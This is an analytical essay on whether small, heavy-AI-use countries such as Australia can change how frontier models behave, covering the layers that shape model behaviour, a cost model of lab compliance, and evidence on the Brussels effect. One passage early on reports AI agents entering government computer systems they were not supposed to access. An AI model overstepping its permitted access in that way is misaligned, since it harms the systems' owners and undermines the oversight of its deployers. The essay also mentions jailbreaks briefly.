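# Whether small countries that use AI heavily can change how frontier models behave

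## What it means for a customer country to change a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, often called labs, train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People almost everywhere use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly through agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most countries are not home to any of these labs. They are customers for frontier models, and they can also pass laws about them. It is unclear whether a small country can change how the models behave, either as a customer or through its laws.

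The question is most relevant to rich countries where people use AI much more than the world average, but which each account for only a tiny share of any lab's total use. Examples include Singapore, Israel, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Canada. Australia and Canada have large economies, so they are small here only in their share of a lab's use.

A minister could announce any concession from a lab as a win over a technology giant, but only some concessions change what users see. Suppose a government wants chatbots to refuse when a teenager uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version. To comply, the lab has to alter the model or put something around it that stops the request, and the user sees a refusal. Now suppose the government wants the lab to notify it within days whenever an agent gets into a computer system it was not supposed to enter. Cabral (2026), in *OpenAI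 admits governments among 'dozens' of entities that could be infiltrated*, reported that OpenAI's models had accessed US government websites, days after a similar incident in Australia. The lab can meet this demand by sending a report, without changing the model.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Model behaviour is what a model says, does and refuses to do. A lab shapes it at several layers, some much easier to vary by country than others.

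In pretraining, the first stage, the lab runs an enormous quantity of text, code and images through the model, which learns to predict what comes next and picks up most of its knowledge. This takes so much computing that one pretrained model normally serves the whole world. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for changing a fundamental feature early in development, after which a company may have to maintain two technology stacks in parallel. Pretraining is about the earliest point at which a model could fork, so a government that wanted some kind of material out of the pretraining data would in effect be asking the lab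 to remove it for everyone.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The lab trains the model further on sample conversations, human ratings and graded tasks to teach it to answer questions, keep a certain tone and decline certain requests. Labs normally do this once for all countries too, but they can afford to post-train a separate version for one country. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government, with post-training for the local Arabic dialect and possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. But the UAE is not an ordinary customer. An investment fund backed by G42 had bought OpenAI shares the previous October, and OpenAI's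 chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion, some of which might again come from Abu Dhabi.

Some labs also publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models towards it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

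The mechanism behind this division is a ranking of instructions, the "chain of command". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, so the wording that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier still explains it:

- Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. They bind every copy of the model, and no later message can override them.
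- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's characteristics, such as age.
- Developer instructions come from businesses and public bodies that build services on the model.
- User instructions come from whoever is typing.
- Guidelines are weak defaults, such as the one against swearing, that context alone can displace.

Governments have no level of their own in this ranking. A ministry that builds a service on the model ranks as a developer, and its citizens rank as users. National law has more influence, since root rules exist partly to keep the model from breaking laws. Mowshowitz noted that the October revision puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" than before. The 2025 text also covers localisation, the adaptation of a product to one country. OpenAI undertook that localisation in its own consumer products would never override anything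 above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that localisation may affect language or tone but may not alter the substance or balance of the facts. Where a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, its response should include a notice of what type of information is missing and why.

On paper, a government can get a change of tone by stating a preference, and can get content removed from answers in its own country by legislating, though the omission would be labelled. This difference matters to a small country deciding whether to negotiate or regulate. OpenAI encourages outside developers and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require it, so a chatbot for a government's internal use could perhaps depart further from the standard product than a public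 one could. OpenAI's "red lines", which rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, apply to all deployments, and the company confirmed that this includes its agreements with governments.

The Spec and the procedure for amending it are the same for every country. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, that staff from many departments approve the final text, and that public feedback is a regular source of revisions. A foreign government can comment like anyone else. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with the October revision, OpenAI again asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Even a government that got a sentence into the Spec would have to check whether the model followed it. OpenAI aims to write the document up to three months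 ahead of what its models do, and it concedes that training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it.

System instructions are easier to change than anything discussed so far, because changing them requires no training. They are text that the company places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and a lab can easily write different ones for different countries. Developers can do much the same for their own services, since most rules in the revised Spec remain defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin noted. A health ministry that wants its own chatbot to be extra careful about drug doses can therefore write the instruction itself, without needing the lab's agreement, but the instruction applies only to the ministry's service.

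Product filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They are also easy to adjust by country, and internet companies have long filtered content to meet local law. Albergotti reported that OpenAI plans to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE and to tell users when Emirati law blocks an answer. Such filters are less reliable than a block on a web page, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next and users find phrasings, or "jailbreaks", that get round the restrictions.

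Usage policies set out what customers may do with the service, and the lab enforces them by monitoring accounts and closing some. OpenAI states that the Spec describes the model and does not cover usage policies, monitoring or enforcement. A lab normally has one set of usage policies worldwide, though it can add terms for one country or one large contract.

The last type of change is to release decisions, meaning which model or feature the lab launches, when, and where. A lab can readily make these decisions country by country, by delaying a launch or leaving a country off the list. The US government has shown the most influence over them. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to give the government a preview of its latest models. The government has also blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion,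 and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop, discussed that episode. The main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" over a technology other countries had come to rely on. A customer country can refuse a model entry to its own market, but this is a much weaker power, and using it denies the country's own users access to the model.

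### Company conduct

Changing a company's conduct is different from changing what its model does. Conduct covers what a lab's staff do about the model, such as whether they report incidents, let outside experts test a system before release, store data inside the country or answer a regulator's questions. Much of what governments obtain from labs is of this kind. Labs probably prefer to give it because a local office can brief a ministry or arrange data storage without retraining the model, and customers elsewhere don't notice.

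The other reason is what governments ask for. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that debates about AI "sovereignty" in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence, market concentration and assured access to the technology, and only rarely on large-scale dangers such as rogue agents. Governments with those worries ask for access, skills and models that suit local conditions. In a typical agreement, announced in November 2026, OpenAI and the Chilean government agreed to support the use of AI in public administration, train civil servants and help local startups. None of those aims requires changing how ChatGPT answers questions. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation. It is non-binding, sets no investment and leaves the details for later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for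 Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*.

Changes in a lab's conduct can still lead to changes in its model's behaviour. If a government's testers find that a model will help plan a poisoning, the lab may well fix the fault in post-training, and users in every country then get the fix. This makes outside testing more valuable to a small country than it looks, because the lab has its own reasons to fix faults it knows about. But the lab decides whether to act on the finding, so a government that only has a right to test or to receive reports needs some other means of pressure if the lab does nothing.

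### What a lab can do with a demand

Siegmann and Anderljung describe how companies respond when a large jurisdiction sets strict rules for a product. A company can abandon the market, make a compliant version for that market and sell another elsewhere, or sell the compliant version more widely because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. For a frontier model, these options are withdrawal, a local version and worldwide change. Withdrawal includes never launching a service in the country. A local version can range from one added system instruction to something as thorough as the Emirati project. The version OpenAI has been piloting in Estonia, a ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum, falls somewhere between.

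A lab may also stay in a small country's market and refuse to do what the government asks. It may contest the rule in court, argue that its existing safeguards are enough, or bet that the regulator lacks the staff to enforce it. Refusing is easy under a non-binding agreement, because the lab can drop its promise without breaking the law.

A worldwide change to a frontier model would show a country's influence most clearly, but it is also the hardest kind to attribute to any one country. Labs revise their models constantly, several governments often want the same thing at once, and a company may present a change it had already planned as a response to a minister. A version made for one country is better evidence of that country's influence, because users elsewhere do not get it.

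Which result follows depends a good deal on customer leverage, the ability to get a change from a supplier because the supplier would lose something by refusing. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance lists market power as a possible source of leverage, but only where it makes a country an "indispensable consumer" of AI services, and a country with a few per cent of a lab's use is not obviously indispensable. The memo adds that leverage may work only once, since a threatened supplier will try to depend less on whoever made the threat. Each side also has an outside option, its best alternative if they fail to agree. The lab can do without the country's business, and the country can use another lab's model or one that it can download and run itself.

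Law can also spread without any bargain with the lab, and the European Union is the standard example. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU because they prefer to offer one product in all markets. In a de jure Brussels effect, other governments copy the EU rule into their own law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected both effects for parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal, and gave the size of the EU market as one reason for the de facto effect. A small country lacks such a market, but it may have better prospects with the de jure effect, since other legislatures can copy a well-drafted law however small the country that wrote it.

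## What a small market is worth to an AI lab, and when the lab would comply

A country like Australia can look like one of a lab's best customers or a minor one, depending on how you count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures that show both. It regularly samples conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot service, and works out how many come from each country.

### The usage index

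According to Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), Australia supplied 1.6% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026. Its score on Anthropic's usage index was 4.1, meaning that its share of Claude.ai use was 4.1 times its share of the world's working-age population, which was therefore about 0.39%. Australia ranked seventh in the world in use per person and eleventh in total use. The sample held a million conversations, so about 16,000 were Australian.

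The same arithmetic limits how large a customer Australia can become. If Australians used Claude at ten times the world average, far above any rate in the February figures for Australia, they would still supply only 3.9% of the traffic. India's index in 2025 was only 0.27, by Anthropic's calculation, but the country ranked second in total use, behind the United States, which had 21.6%. A lab weighing a government's demand has more reason to care about the country's total use than about how much each person uses its models.

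Per-person rankings also change a lot. The table compares the February figures with earlier index values from Anthropic's 2025 report and from Rozumny's *Claude AI Usage by Country*, which used a November 2025 sample.

| Country | 2025 report | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 | 4.90 | above Australia |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 4.19 | above Australia |
| Australia | 4.1 | 3.27 | 4.1 |
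| New Zealand | 4.1 | – | below Australia |
| South Korea | 3.7 | 3.12 | below Australia |
| Canada | 2.9 | 3.15 | above Australia |
| United States | – | 3.69 | above Australia |
| Switzerland | – | 3.21 | above Australia |

Australia had the same index in the first and last of these samples but fell from third place to seventh because Switzerland, Canada, Luxembourg and the United States moved ahead of it. Israel's index fell by almost a third between the first two samples. Because indexes and rankings can change this much, a country's rank at any one time is weak support for a claim to special treatment.

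Income explains much of which countries rank near the top. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had, on average, a 0.7% higher index. At that rate, a country twice as rich per person as another would have an index about 62% higher, and one ten times as rich would have an index about five times as high. This is a correlation, and Anthropic notes that the countries with the heaviest use also tend to have good internet connections and economies built on knowledge work. Still, it suggests that the small high-usage markets have less room to grow than poorer countries do. If people in India, Indonesia and Nigeria start using Claude more as they get richer, Australia's share of the total could shrink even while Australians use Claude more every year.

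The index covers only Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so it is better evidence of a country's importance to Anthropic than to AI labs in general. A country where people mostly use ChatGPT or Gemini could use AI heavily and still have a low Claude index.

### From traffic to money

Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market, and the accounts it has had to publish allow a rough estimate of the revenue from a country's share of its traffic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026. Australia accounts for 1.6% of Claude.ai traffic. If it accounted for the same share of revenue, it would have brought in about $270 million that quarter, or about $1.1 billion over a year at the same rate. These Australian revenue figures are illustrations and do not come from Anthropic's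 accounts.

Anthropic could absorb the loss of a billion dollars a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than twice the illustrative quarterly figure for Australia. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion overall. At that pace, Anthropic's growth would make up for the loss of the whole Australian market in about five days.

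Chatbot traffic is a poor guide to revenue, however, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from elsewhere. Businesses usually connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API) and pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Business customers who pay by use accounted for about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many customers buy access through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces rather than from Anthropic, as *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes. A Chinese news brief, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (东方财富网, 2026), put sales through such partners at about 47% of the 2025 total and subscriptions at under 20%. A bank in Sydney that runs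 Claude through Amazon's cloud may therefore be a valuable customer even though its use isn't counted in Claude.ai conversations.

The same brief helps to correct for this, because it reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Those countries accounted for 78.4% of Claude.ai use in the 2025 report, compared with 21.6% for the United States. If Australian use earned Anthropic the average rate for countries outside the United States, Australia would account for about 0.7% of revenue, or $115 million in the third quarter of 2026. At the American rate, its share would be nearly 5%, or about $840 million.

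The true figure is probably between the two. Australia is much richer than the average foreign country, which would push the figure up. But Australians use Claude less for coding than people elsewhere do. In the February sample, computing and mathematical tasks made up a share of Australian use 8 percentage points below the global figure. Coding is a larger part of business use than of chatbot use (44% of API traffic against 36% on Claude.ai in Anthropic's 2025 data), so Australian companies may buy less than the chatbot figures suggest. Some sales for Australian use may also be recorded in the United States, because a multinational might pay for its Australian staff through its American head office. The estimates differ by a factor of seven, but even on the highest, Anthropic would keep 95% of its revenue if it lost Australia.

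By leaving, the lab would lose the revenue from these sales minus the costs it would no longer have to pay. Kahn reported that running the models for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic would save that cost on its Australian sales if it stopped serving Australians, but it would still have to pay to develop the next model. In the $1.1 billion illustration, it would therefore lose about $920 million a year. This is much more than Anthropic's overall profitability would suggest, because its adjusted operating margin, which Nolan put at only 15% in the third quarter, is what remains after research and other costs that would hardly fall if one small country left.

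A lab loses less by leaving a market when computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that cost far more than its long-term contracts. A lab in this position could give the capacity that Australians stop using to customers elsewhere, or rent less short-term capacity. If other customers took up two thirds of the freed capacity at similar prices, the loss from leaving would drop from $920 million to around $300 million a year.

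A small country would have more leverage as a customer in a slump than it has during a shortage, and conditions could reverse quickly. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Franzen reported that some of the contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. Its customers have made far fewer commitments, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell short of what Anthropic had planned for, it would be paying for idle machines and would have no other customers waiting to take over Australia's share. Losing Australia would then leave Anthropic worse off by nearly the full amount of its Australian revenue.

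### The lab's choice as a formula

A lab facing a strict rule can choose one of the three responses Siegmann and Anderljung describe, or it can stay in the market and refuse to comply. We can compare the annual costs of these four options, spreading one-off costs over the years in which they matter.

- M is the yearly margin from the market.
- X is whatever else the lab would lose by leaving, such as broken contracts, a closed office, or customers in other countries who start to doubt that the service will last.
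- G is the cost of changing the product everywhere. It includes engineering and testing, and also the business lost among users elsewhere who dislike the change.
- L is the cost of building and maintaining a local version.
- P is the precedent cost, meaning what the lab expects to lose because other governments see the concession and ask for the same.
- F is the expected penalty for staying and refusing, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the lab will really have to pay it.

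A lab that complies will choose the cheaper way of doing so and then bear the precedent cost as well, so compliance costs min(G, L) + P, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Refusing costs F. Leaving costs M + X. The lab complies if

min(G, L) + P < F and min(G, L) + P < M + X.

If the lab complies, it makes the change worldwide only when G is no greater than L. If refusing or withdrawing would cost less than complying, the lab refuses when F is lower than M + X and withdraws when F is higher.

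In the examples below, M is the $300 million from the Australian illustration and X is $50 million, so leaving costs the lab $350 million. The other numbers are invented, and all figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Demand | G | L | P | F | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to make nude images of real people | 10 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 350 | Worldwide change |
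| Decline questions about candidates just before an election | 400 | 8 | 20 | 60 | 28 | 350 | Local version |
| The same, when many governments would want their own rule | 400 | 8 | 100 | 60 | 108 | 350 | Refusal |
| The same, with a still higher precedent cost and heavy fines | 400 | 8 | 400 | 500 | 408 | 350 | Withdrawal |

The first demand is to remove something that few legitimate users anywhere would miss. A worldwide change costs $10 million. A local version costs $15 million, because the lab has to work out which users are in Australia, test two versions separately and deal with people who get round the restriction by pretending to be abroad. With the precedent cost of $5 million, the worldwide change comes to $15 million, well below the expected penalty, so the lab complies by making the change in every country.

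The election rule is different because refusing to discuss candidates would annoy users in every country that had not asked for it. The lab can avoid this by adding an $8 million filter for Australia, so it complies there and leaves the product unchanged elsewhere. In the third example, the rule and the market are the same, but the lab expects other governments to ask for their own lists of forbidden questions. This raises the cost of complying above the expected penalty, so the lab stays in the market and refuses to comply.

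In the fourth example, the lab expects so many imitators that compliance would cost $408 million, and the government has raised the expected penalty to $500 million. Leaving would cost $350 million, so the lab leaves. If the Australian market were twice as valuable, with M at $600 million, leaving would cost $650 million and the lab would comply. It would still comply with a local version, even if M were $10 billion, because the choice between a local and a worldwide change depends only on whether G or L is smaller.

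The size of a market affects whether a lab complies, while divisibility, meaning how cheaply the lab can offer different versions in different countries, determines how far the change spreads. Even a small country can cause a worldwide change if its market is worth more to the lab than the change costs and a separate version is not worth maintaining. The history of earlier product rules gives some evidence of how often this happens.

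Under the formula, there is also a limit to what a government can achieve by raising fines. In the third example, the government could make the lab comply by raising the expected penalty from $60 million to above $108 million, either with larger fines or with a regulator that is more likely to impose them. In the fourth example, no fine would work, because once the penalty exceeds the cost of leaving, a larger one only gives the lab more reason to leave. That cost, M + X, is therefore the most that a country can make a lab spend on compliance, however severe its law.

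When a small country makes a demand, the precedent cost is often likely to be the lab's largest cost of complying. In the last two examples, the filter costs $8 million, while the precedent costs $100 million or $400 million. A lab may therefore refuse Australia something it could easily provide, because fifty other countries could then ask for the same thing. A government has a better chance with a demand that the lab would be content to grant to every country that asked.

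Rapid growth helps small countries because a lab's revenue from them can outgrow the cost of meeting their demands. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, and 1.6% of that would have been $73 million. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the same 1.6% is worth nearly fifteen times as much. The cost of a local filter probably did not rise fifteen-fold, so demands that were once too expensive for a market of Australia's size may now be worth meeting. Growth does less to offset the precedent cost, because that depends on the lab's business in all other countries, which has also been growing.

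The formula treats market size as separate from G, but the two are related. When a small country asks for an unpopular change, nearly all the users who would dislike a worldwide version live elsewhere, so G is high. When a very large market asks for one, the rule already covers many of those users, so G is lower. Market size can therefore affect how widely a lab applies a change, but only through G.

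The two ways of complying may also set different precedents. Once a lab makes a local version for one country, every other government knows it can make one. A worldwide change leaves them less to ask for on that subject, though it may still encourage them to ask for something else. A lab worried mainly about many separate national demands might therefore choose the worldwide change even if G were somewhat higher than L.

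G can even be negative if the lab decides that the change improves the product. The lab would then make the change whoever pointed out the problem, and the country contributes by pointing it out. Outside testing can work this way without any market power.

### What the country would lose

Heavy use raises M, which makes a country more valuable to the lab, but it also makes the country rely more on the lab. In the February sample, 46% of Australian conversations were for work, and Anthropic estimated that the average task would have taken a skilled professional 2.7 hours without AI. If the government banned Claude, people would have to do this work themselves, move it to another model or leave it undone, and more people would complain in a country that used it heavily.

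This weakens the threat of a ban, because the lab knows that the government would be hurting its own citizens. If the penalty for refusing is a ban, F in the formula is roughly the chance that the government will carry out the ban multiplied by M + X, the amount the lab would lose. With a chance of one in five and M + X at $350 million, the expected penalty is $70 million, which is enough to obtain the first two demands in the table but not the third.

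Now suppose Australians use Claude twice as much, so that M rises to $600 million and M + X to $650 million. If the government were just as willing to impose a ban, the expected penalty would rise to $130 million, and the lab would concede the third demand as well. But ministers may be more reluctant to impose a ban when twice as much work depends on the service. If the chance of a ban falls to one in ten, the expected penalty is $65 million, slightly less than it was before usage doubled.

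Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how easily users can switch. The most overrepresented uses in Australia include organising personal life, support with health and well-being, and workplace correspondence. Other labs' chatbots can do these things too, so if only Claude were banned, most Australians might have to do little more than change their habits. A ban would disrupt a company more if it had built its own software around Claude and had to rewrite and retest it. A ban on every frontier model would disrupt both groups far more, so it is harder to believe that a government would impose one.

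A government might therefore do better with a rule that binds all labs equally than these examples suggest. If one lab leaves and its rivals stay, the rivals will take its customers and perhaps keep them. The lab that left would have a high X, and the country would lose little. The risk for the government is that all the labs refuse or leave together. This is most likely when the precedent cost is high for all of them, and it is one reason for a country to keep suppliers outside the leading labs.

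Heavy use makes the threat of a ban less believable, but it doesn't weaken the threat of a fine in the same way, because a government can collect a fine while people go on using the service. Heavy use also raises the largest fine that the lab would pay rather than leave. But voters who depend on the service may dislike a large fine almost as much as a ban if they think it will drive the lab out, and the lab can encourage that belief by saying publicly that it might leave.

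## When one jurisdiction's rules change products worldwide

Companies have often applied EU rules to customers the rules do not protect. Siegmann and Anderljung list EU laws on chemicals, toy safety and personal data among those that changed, to some degree, what companies did in the United States. The legal scholar Anu Bradford explained the pattern in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She gives five conditions for it, which we can also apply to a small country.

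### Bradford's five conditions

Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, summarise the conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread through the market:

- Market size: the market is so valuable that companies would rather adapt than leave.
- Regulatory capacity: the government has the expertise to write the rules and the legal authority to enforce them.
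- Strict rules: regulators want strict rules and are willing to enforce them, so companies expect a breach to be expensive.
- Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that stays put, such as the consumers who buy the product, so a company cannot escape them by relocating.
- Non-divisibility: it is expensive to make different versions for different places.

Market size, capacity, strictness and inelastic targets together lead a company to comply inside the jurisdiction. Non-divisibility then spreads the change abroad, because a company that has paid to change once may find it cheaper to do the same everywhere. In the formula above, this is the case where G is no greater than L. Bradford adds that companies which have adapted may lobby their home governments for similar rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. This would turn a de facto effect into a de jure one, but Siegmann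 and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, on environmental management, where anyone had shown this happening.

They also wrote out the company's decision as an inequality. In a simplified form, a company that has already adapted its product for the EU will sell the same product elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − D.

R₁ is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant product, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the same amounts for a non-compliant version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The one-off cost of meeting the EU rule is on neither side, because the company has already paid it. A rule that is expensive to meet once but costs almost nothing per user can therefore spread easily, if the first market is large enough to make companies pay the one-off cost.

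### What happened to Canadians' data requests

Canada was a good place to test the theory because its federal privacy law did not change when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. People in both places already had the right to ask a company for the data it held on them. In 2018, volunteers working with Mahieu and colleagues sent 80 such requests from Canada and the EU to 35 multinational airlines and social media companies. They abandoned four of the requests. The researchers compared the answers with those in two studies from 2013, and called an answer "facilitative" if it was reasonably prompt, detailed and helpful.

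| Requests | Facilitative answers, 2013 | Facilitative answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, social media | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Canada, airlines | no data | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| EU, social media | 5 of 28 (18%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| EU, airlines | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for sector, company location and the volunteer's persistence. Where EU law did not apply, because neither the company nor the person was in the EU, the odds of a facilitative answer were 2.37 times as high in 2018 as in 2013. From the sample's baseline chance of 27%, this would be a rise to about 47%. Where EU law did apply, the odds were 2.5 times as high. The model gave an 82% probability that answers outside EU law had improved, and a 91% probability for those under it.

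An 82% probability is modest support, and the Canadian comparison over time depends on a single good answer in 2013. Companies everywhere might also have become better at handling these requests over five years, which would explain why both groups improved by about the same amount. Mahieu and colleagues find this unlikely because it would mean the GDPR had done nothing in Europe either.

The companies' privacy policies are better evidence. Almost all the companies rewrote theirs in April or May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, and most showed Canadians and Europeans the same text. Before the change, 9 of 33 policies mentioned a right to complain to a regulator, compared with 34 of 35 afterwards. A gradual trend is unlikely to explain why so many companies made the same change within two months.

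Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. Europeans have both rights under the GDPR. We can't tell from that figure alone how many sites offered these rights before the GDPR. The other 42% did not offer Americans both, even though the EU is a huge market.

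How far a change spread seems to have depended on what the company had to alter. A privacy policy is expensive to write, but showing it to one more person costs almost nothing, so companies mostly showed it to everyone. Some, such as WeChat, still reserved a section on users' rights for EU residents. Tools that let users download their own data also cost little per extra user, and companies often provided them in countries where no law required it.

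Mahieu and colleagues saw no sign that companies had changed how they use people's data, though most policies were too vague for them to be sure. They cite one newspaper that did change, the New York Times, which stopped targeting advertisements by readers' behaviour, but only for its European readers.

The GDPR barely altered the right of access itself. It mainly changed enforcement, and Mahieu and colleagues think companies improved because they expected regulators to use their stronger powers. A country that copies the text of a strict law but lacks a credible regulator should therefore expect much less from it.

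### Forecasts for the AI Act

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's conditions and applied them to the proposed AI Act. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI. They expected rules to spread more easily in an industry with a few large companies, since these can all adopt the same standard without any of them falling behind its rivals. They thought a worldwide effect was most likely where compliance would require changes early in development, and less likely where a company could simply add a notice for European users.

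| Part of the Act | Worldwide effect expected in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and other products under EU safety law | Likely | Duties postponed to August 2028 |
| Systems for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Rules enforceable since August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, probably weak | In effect since August 2026 |
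| Bans, for example on social scoring | Mostly unlikely | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The postponements described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mean that nobody can yet check the forecasts about high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models matter more to the labs. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

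The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. If expected enforcement matters as much for AI as it did for data protection, the labs' behaviour over the next year or two will be better evidence than their behaviour so far.

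### Companies that cite the Act

Supporters of the Brussels effect can point to a widely quoted figure from 2026. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and that 53% of those cited the Act. About 205 companies therefore cited the Act, and about 96 of them, or 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU.

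The 47% would be more informative alongside the share of all sampled companies based outside the EU. If that share were 80%, for instance, non-EU companies would be citing the Act much less often than EU companies do. A company based outside the EU also isn't necessarily following the Act voluntarily. The Act covers companies anywhere if people in the EU use their AI systems or the output, so many of the 96 may be legally required to comply. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates this extraterritorial reach from cases in which other legislatures copy the law. Both differ from a company choosing to give customers elsewhere the European version of a product.

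A company can cite the AI Act in its annual report without changing its software. Hajdari reports that only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters found that 72% of companies did not assess their AI's impact. The analysis is decent evidence that some large companies outside the EU, especially American technology companies, pay attention to the Act.

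### The labs and the EU code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that frontier labs could choose to sign. Independent experts wrote the code, and it gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

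Meta called the code too restrictive and xAI accused it of overreach, TechInformed reported. But companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act, so Meta must prove its compliance some other way, as must xAI on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The signatures therefore show that most of the leading labs wanted an easy route to compliance in a large market. They are weaker evidence that the code made the labs do anything new.

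The labs were already doing much of what the safety chapter asks for. Anthropic published the first version of its policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since the same year, before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the code's requirements with the labs' frameworks, including one from Meta, which had refused to sign the code. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it said it had long championed the code's principles. For a lab in this position, compliance requires little change, and the rule's first effect is to make it harder to abandon a practice later. Anthropic can revise its voluntary policy whenever it likes, as it did in February 2026.

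Both companies have since written separate documents to satisfy regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU code. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework likewise covers SB 53 and what the company calls "other regulatory requirements". Each lab evidently found it easier to write one document than one for each regulator.

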